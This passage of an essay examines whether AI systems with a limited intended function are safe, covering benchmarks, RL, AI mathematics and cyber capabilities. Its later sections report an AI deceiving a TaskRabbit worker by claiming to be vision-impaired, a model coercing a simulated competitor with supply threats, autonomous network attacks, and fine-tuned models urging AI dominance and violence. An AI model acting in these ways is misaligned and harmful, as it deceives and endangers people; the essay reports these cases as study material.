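| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed older material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons.

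Each side has a point. The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models used different harnesses. But the Provider Adapter lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and gives it no information about how any game works. A person who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would also play badly.

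Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, which makes a model write the rules of a game as a computer program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. On the public games, they report a score of 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13.33 per cent in ARC Prize's own test, with no change to the model's parameters. ARC Prize has not verified this result. The games were public, and the team reran those with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result. Even so, such a large gain suggests that a low score can reflect how people use a model as well as what it has learned. Some of the credit belongs to Schema's designers, who supplied a method for investigating an unknown game.

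About 500 members of the public played the games to set the human baseline, which is the median number of actions taken by those who completed a level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It also invented a compact notation for its notes. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs identify mechanisms by colour. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model is "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

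ARC Prize does not claim that this amounts to general intelligence. The games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation also believes that a truly general system should be able to solve them with the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

The prompt did not include the rules of each game, and the scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish, so Astra had to discover the rules by playing. This matters for the calculator argument because it goes beyond producing a new output and is hard to describe as repeating something from the training data. It is less clear that exploring an unfamiliar game is a new skill. The training data include a great deal about games, and OpenAI could also have trained the model on games like these, though outsiders cannot check whether it did. The results are strong evidence that a model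 can combine familiar skills to handle rules that are new to it.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

A model trained to imitate people can become better than the people it imitates, at least at chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict the next move in records of games between people rated below a set level. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000, roughly the level of a casual player, reached a rating of about 1,500.

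Their explanation is that the model takes something like a majority vote. Suppose a position has one good move and six bad ones, and each player in the training data finds the good move 40 per cent of the time and makes each of the bad moves 10 per cent of the time. A model that predicts these players accurately gives the good move a probability of 40 per cent. If it picks moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, it plays the position only as well as a typical player. If it always picks the most probable move, it plays the good move every time.

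Programs usually control this with a setting called temperature, *T*. They raise each probability to the power of 1/*T* and divide by the total, so a low temperature favours the most probable move:

new probability of move *i* = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

At a temperature of 1, the good move keeps its probability of 40 per cent. At 0.5, its probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73 per cent. At 0.1, it is more than 99.99 per cent.

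The vote works only if the players make different mistakes. Suppose in another position 55 per cent of players fall for the same trap and only 30 per cent find the good move. A program that always picks the most probable move will fall into the trap every time, and do worse than the average player. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outplay them, and suggested that those players' games were not varied enough.

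This refutes the claim that a model can never do better than the examples it learned from. But it does not show a new skill, or even a new combination of skills. The model played the same game as the players it learned from, and in my illustration some of those players would have found each good move.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning depends less on imitation, because an automatic check can reward a solution that no person wrote. AlphaZero learned chess this way, without any human games. But a language model has to produce a correct solution at least occasionally before training can reward it, so researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

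Yue and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and let each model try every problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

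1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The table uses two invented problems to show how this can change a comparison.

| | Before: one attempt | Before: 256 attempts | After: one attempt | After: 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 1.5% | 96% | 45% | 50% |

After training, this model is much better on a single attempt. But with 256 attempts, the untrained version solves more problems, because training favored the solutions that worked for problem A and eliminated the rare ones that worked for problem B. Yue and colleagues found the same general pattern in real models. They concluded that current methods mostly make a model more likely to find solutions it could already find.

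Later papers disputed this. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, reports that a small model trained for much longer than usual, and on a wider range of problems, solved some problems that the original model never solved in any of its attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained models did better than the originals even with many attempts.

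Counting attempts cannot fully settle whether a model already had an ability. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have about a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Even a network with random parameters would eventually produce the correct proof. Saying that an ability was "already there" is therefore informative only if the model succeeded often enough for someone to notice.

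If a capability is something a system does reliably, then training that raises the success rate from 2 to 90 per cent has added a capability, wherever the first successes came from. Yue's result still suggests that short training of this kind won't take a model far from what pretraining gave it. Longer training may not have the same limit, since AlphaZero progressed from random moves to expert play.

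### New mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for results outside the training data. If nobody has solved a problem, the training data can't contain its solution. Experts can also check a proposed proof without knowing how the model found it.

It can be hard to tell whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. This was useful research, but it is what one would expect from a system that retrieves material from its training data or the web.

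Later results are harder to explain this way. According to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in May 2026. The goal of the problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the maximum is five of the six pairs, reached when two equilateral triangles share a side. The difficulty is finding how the maximum grows as the number of points increases.

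Bubeck says that OpenAI's model found the proof by its own reasoning, without Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically. OpenAI has not released the original reasoning, only a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another of the company's models. Mathematicians can still check the proof, but it is difficult to study how the model found it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the best-known critics of claims about AI reasoning, accepts that the model solved the problem.

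Other claims need more care. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to "rediscover or improve" solutions to 67 problems, and only the improvements count as new. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that if removing any single link never cuts a network in two, the network has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. OpenAI made this claim in its own post about ARC-AGI-3, which is weaker evidence than a proof that independent mathematicians have checked.

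Kambhampati thinks reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On his account, training gives a model many examples of what the steps of a proof look like. The model combines similar steps into a plausible result, which someone can verify. The steps it writes may help simply by making useful text more likely to follow, as mumbling can help a person remember something.

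He may be right about the process. It would explain why these models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where training can reward answers automatically. But if approximate retrieval can produce a proof that mathematicians had not found since 1946, it is not retrieval in the ordinary sense, and a model that "only recombines" its data is not very limited by that. Human mathematicians also build proofs largely from known techniques.

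A model's proof of an open problem is a new output and probably a new combination of techniques. The training data contain many proofs, so the result does not show that proving theorems was a new skill for the model. It also does not show whether the model relies on a few compact ideas or on many separate tricks, the question that matters to Krakauer and colleagues.

### Looking for a new skill

The clearest counterexample to the argument would be a reliable skill that was entirely absent from the training data. Anthropic has made a similar-sounding claim about its model Claude Fable 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the company says the model controls physical robots much better than its predecessors did, including in tasks that nobody had "explicitly" trained it for.

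On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. It also beat most of the systems built specifically to control robots, much as general-purpose language models have overtaken dedicated translators. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's description of robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under the model's control.

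If these results hold up, they are strong evidence against the view that a language model's function is limited to text. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out related training. Anthropic could have trained the model on other robotics tasks, and its training text probably includes robot software, engineering manuals and descriptions of how to unscrew things. The model may have combined skills it had learned separately in a new way, and nobody outside Anthropic can search the training data to find out.

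Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model only on text from before a certain date, then testing it on ideas that came later. For example, they could train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test would resemble the Kalamang one, except that the training data would be missing a discovery instead of a language.

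Such a test needs careful preparation. Later ideas can leak into the data, because old books often reach the web with modern introductions and footnotes, and a scanned page may carry the wrong date. The questions can also reveal the answer, since a model asked whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time only has to agree. And a researcher who knows the answer can easily pick the one promising reply out of a thousand.

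A failure would also be difficult to interpret. The model might fail because it had too little to learn from, since there is far less digitised text from before 1911 than developers use to train a current model. Failing also wouldn't distinguish the model from most physicists alive in 1911, since almost none of them discovered general relativity. Smaller discoveries would make a fairer test, especially ones that several people made independently soon after the cut-off date, because the older text must have contained enough for a person to find them.

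## Does a limited function make a system safe?

People who compare AI to a calculator often conclude that it cannot be dangerous. They reason that a system that can do only its job will never break into a bank's computers unless somebody builds it to do that. Stuart Russell's short example of this reasoning is that calculators have not taken over the world.

Two surveys titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, one by Yampolskiy (2021) and a longer one by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), collect many other versions. One is that AI systems are artefacts that people build "for very specific purposes". Another, from the computer scientist Peter Bentley, is that solving a new problem "always requires the hard work of inventing and implementing yet another algorithm". Both surveys treat such views as errors and often dismiss them in a sentence or two, so the surveys are more useful as collections than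 as rebuttals.

The conclusion that a limited system is safe can rest on any of three claims:

- the system will lack the capability to do serious harm
- it will lack any motive to do harm
- it will stay under human direction.

The calculator analogy mainly supports the claim about capability. A calculator also has no motives and does nothing until someone presses a key, but these traits don't come from its narrow function. A system could perform a thousand tasks without having motives, and one that performs a single task could run unattended for years.

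### Saba's argument

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post for Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba, a research scientist at Northeastern University, argues that large language models "on their own are harmless" because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so cannot decide to hurt anyone. His argument does not rely on the models being narrow. He calls them a monumental achievement and accepts that they can write code and answer questions about virtually any subject. He also sets aside the harm people do by misusing things, such as knives or nuclear energy.

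He adds an argument about planning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To achieve a harmful goal, a system needs a plan made up of smaller goals.
2. Before it moves on to the next of these, it has to know that it has achieved the last one.
3. To know that, it has to determine what is true now that was not true before.
4. A language model cannot determine what is true.
5. Therefore, a language model cannot carry out the plan.

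This argument does not depend on the goal being harmful. If it were sound, a language model could not carry out a harmless plan either, such as finding a mistake in a program, correcting it and checking the result. But a model that can run code does this by running the program's tests and reading whether they passed. It can then go on to the next step, whether or not that counts as knowing the result. The argument is stronger against the "passive" text predictor that Saba describes, which cannot observe the results of what it does.

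### Mythos Preview and computer security

A recent case tests the claim about capability. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding security weaknesses in software and writing programs that exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. It attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and says the same improvements made the model better at repairing weaknesses.

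This is plausible, since fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. In a test on Firefox weaknesses that Mozilla had already fixed, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown weaknesses, including one that was 27 years old, so it cannot simply have remembered them from its training data.

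The word "explicitly" leaves the same gap here as in Anthropic's claim about robots, since the training text very probably includes discussions of security flaws. That gap hardly matters for safety. If Anthropic's account is right, a company trying to build a better general model produced one that was also much better at attacking computers, so the company's purpose did not show how dangerous the model would be.

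The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level security challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The table includes later results for a newer version of the same model, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

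| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

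Other groups disagree about how surprising the results were. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known weaknesses (likely range 3 to 13 months). The model's advantage in finding weaknesses is less clear, because companies also began to spend far more on looking for them. The model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used data-transfer program. *The AI Security Landscape*, a statement from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that the cyber skills of current models follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump.

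A skill that is a by-product of training can still improve at a predictable rate. In February 2026, before testing Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI could make this estimate only because it had been measuring the skill.

### Motives

AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the networks and told it to attack them, so the results are evidence of what the model can do, not of what it would do unprompted. Someone can accept that language models have dangerous capabilities and still argue, as Saba does, that they have no motive to use them.

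Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that evolution gave people their desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. LeCun considers the objection that a robot told to fetch coffee might destroy everything in its path. He replies that only engineers who were both extremely talented and extremely careless would build such a robot without obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy answers that these drives could appear without anyone adding them, for economic and game-theoretic reasons. For example, more money or computing power would help a system pursue almost any goal.

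A system could therefore behave badly while pursuing an ordinary goal it was given. According to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), Mythos Preview behaved like a ruthless executive in a simulated business, making a competitor dependent on it for supplies and threatening to cut off the supply. The model may have been imitating the many ruthless executives in its training text, so this does not show that it wanted power for itself.

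In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers goals separately from capabilities and says it does not believe the model has "dangerous coherent goals". A model with dangerous skills could still lack such goals. But this judgement is about one model, and Anthropic had to investigate to reach it because it could not infer the model's goals from its function.

### The insecure code experiment

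An experiment that Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 shows how poorly developers can predict a model's tendencies, even when they know exactly what they added to its training. The researchers took language models already trained to behave well, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and fine-tuned them on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security weaknesses. They then asked the models about other subjects.

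According to a Japanese-language summary from Nature Asia, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect. But the fine-tuned model also gave "misaligned" answers, meaning ones at odds with its developers' intentions, to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model sometimes answered that humans should be subservient to AI. At other times it gave harmful or violent advice.

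*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that the researchers also ran. They fine-tuned models on secure code in one and on insecure code presented as educational in the other. Neither produced the effect. The educational version also contained flawed code, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. Perhaps the models learned something about the kind of assistant that gives people faulty code without a good reason.

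Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment", though they did not mean an ability that appears with scale. According to Nature Asia's English summary, they suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in other tasks, though how this behaviour spreads remains unclear. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the change as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

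Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a weaker source, reports another explanation. According to the post, researchers who repeated the fine-tuning found that separate runs produced the same internal representation of general misalignment, and that this general solution had a lower loss than one confined to the training task. If so, behaving badly in general was easier to learn than behaving badly only in that task. Both explanations could be right, since one describes what the model lost and the other why training had such a broad effect. The post also reports that AI safety experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the result.

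Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the broad misalignment appeared "in some cases". GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to about 80 per cent of the selected questions. The experiment also does not refute Saba's view that language models have no desires. A model could produce a hostile character's words without wanting anything, though a person who followed its violent advice could still get hurt.

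The experiment also shows that giving a general model one narrow job does not make it a narrow system. A spam filter trained on wrong labels would send the wrong emails to the junk folder and do nothing else. GPT-4o could still talk about philosophy after its training on code, so much more could go wrong.

### Human direction

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that AI systems depend on people to activate them and give them a purpose. He imagines an automatic car factory that starts when a person presses a button and cannot stop until it has finished or failed. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts. The resulting car works but differs from the intended design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to adapt, arguing that they were running a program that had allowed for adaptation from the start.

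He is mainly concerned with who is responsible for what machines do, and his argument may be a good reason not to blame the robots. It is less reassuring about safety, because the person who pressed the button did not foresee the new part and could not have stopped the robots from making it. If the part fails on a motorway, the driver is in the same danger whether or not a human started the process.

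Calderonio's real example is a test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center. The model needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. The testers had set the goal, suggested using the worker, and prompted the model to reason about its reply, but they had not told it to lie.

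Close human control would not remove the danger either, because some people want to do harm. A model that obeys an attacker is hardly safe, though some sceptics in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey say that people are the danger, not AI, and that may be true in many cases. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic first released the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could secure important systems before models with similar skills became widely available.

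### Narrow systems as a safety measure

The sceptics are right that narrow systems don't develop abilities outside their field. Deep Blue would never have learned to attack a computer network, however many games of chess it played. Some people propose building AI this way on purpose. Yampolskiy describes their view under the heading "AI Can be Just a Tool". They think people could make do with assistants for particular fields, such as satellite navigation, instead of an independent general system.

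This proposal is sensible because a system that lacks a dangerous capability cannot use it by accident or on a criminal's orders. Yampolskiy objects that the line between a tool and a general system is fuzzy, and will probably shift as the tool gains capabilities. Such a shift seems likely for products built on language models, which developers keep improving. It is less of a problem for a route planner, which will not gain unrelated skills unless somebody adds them.

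The proposal requires systems whose construction limits what they can do. A shop can instruct a chatbot to discuss only deliveries, but the underlying model keeps its other skills, and a customer may find a way to use them. A route planner that can output only a list of roads has no other skills to misuse.

Narrow systems can also do harm within their own function. A program that only calculates radiotherapy doses could kill a patient by getting one wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss an example in which a robot dog hurts a child. The designers had programmed the robot to save battery power and let it gallop, and one writer says they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They should have, but this is easier to see after an accident. Narrowness limits the kinds of harm a system can do, which makes it easier to know what to check, but it does not limit how serious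 the harm can be.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose models in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses both intended purpose and capability, two of the ideas that the calculator argument conflates. How the Act treats an AI system depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system for screening job applicants, for example, can count as high-risk because of that use. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its capabilities, as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

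In July 2025, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* to explain who has to follow the rules for these models. Under the main test, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

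To get a sense of that number, a common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For PaLM, this gives

6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴

or about 25 times the threshold.

The guidelines exclude models that exceed the computation threshold but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, enlarging images, forecasting the weather or gaming. A weather model trained with as much computation as PaLM would therefore be excluded. This is consistent with the calculator argument about such systems, but not about language models. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission regards the ability to generate language as a strong sign of general-purpose capabilities. The threshold is also only indicative, according to the commentary, so a model below it can count as general-purpose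 if it is broad enough.

The boundary is imprecise. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) criticizes the lack of a definition for "significant generality", which leaves companies to assess their own models closely. The guidelines are not legally binding, but CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission will use them to guide enforcement.

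### Testing for abilities nobody aimed at

If Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview only on the tasks it wanted the model to do, it could have missed how good the model was at attacking computers. Testers therefore also look for dangerous skills, whether or not anyone intended them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, in fields including computer security, chemistry and biology. Forecasts cannot replace this work, because forecasters also have to choose a test first.

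Testing a model once is not enough. The newer version of Mythos Preview, which was not a new model release, completed a simulated attack that the first version never had. Results also depend on how much a model may write in each attempt. For one set of tasks, AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do.

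Rare behaviour is easy to miss in testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, testers who ask it 300 questions have about a 74 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing no dangerous answers. They would need to ask about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At that rate, a chatbot with millions of users would give dangerous answers every day.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, found horror stories about AI hard to take seriously because he could not see why anybody would install it on a large scale without a lot of testing. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, whose survey includes him among the sceptics, reply that some risks are hard to find until a product is in use, and that companies may want to release it quickly. His argument also depends on what people test. Someone who checked only the code written by Betley's fine-tuned GPT-4o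 would have found the security weaknesses but not the violent advice.
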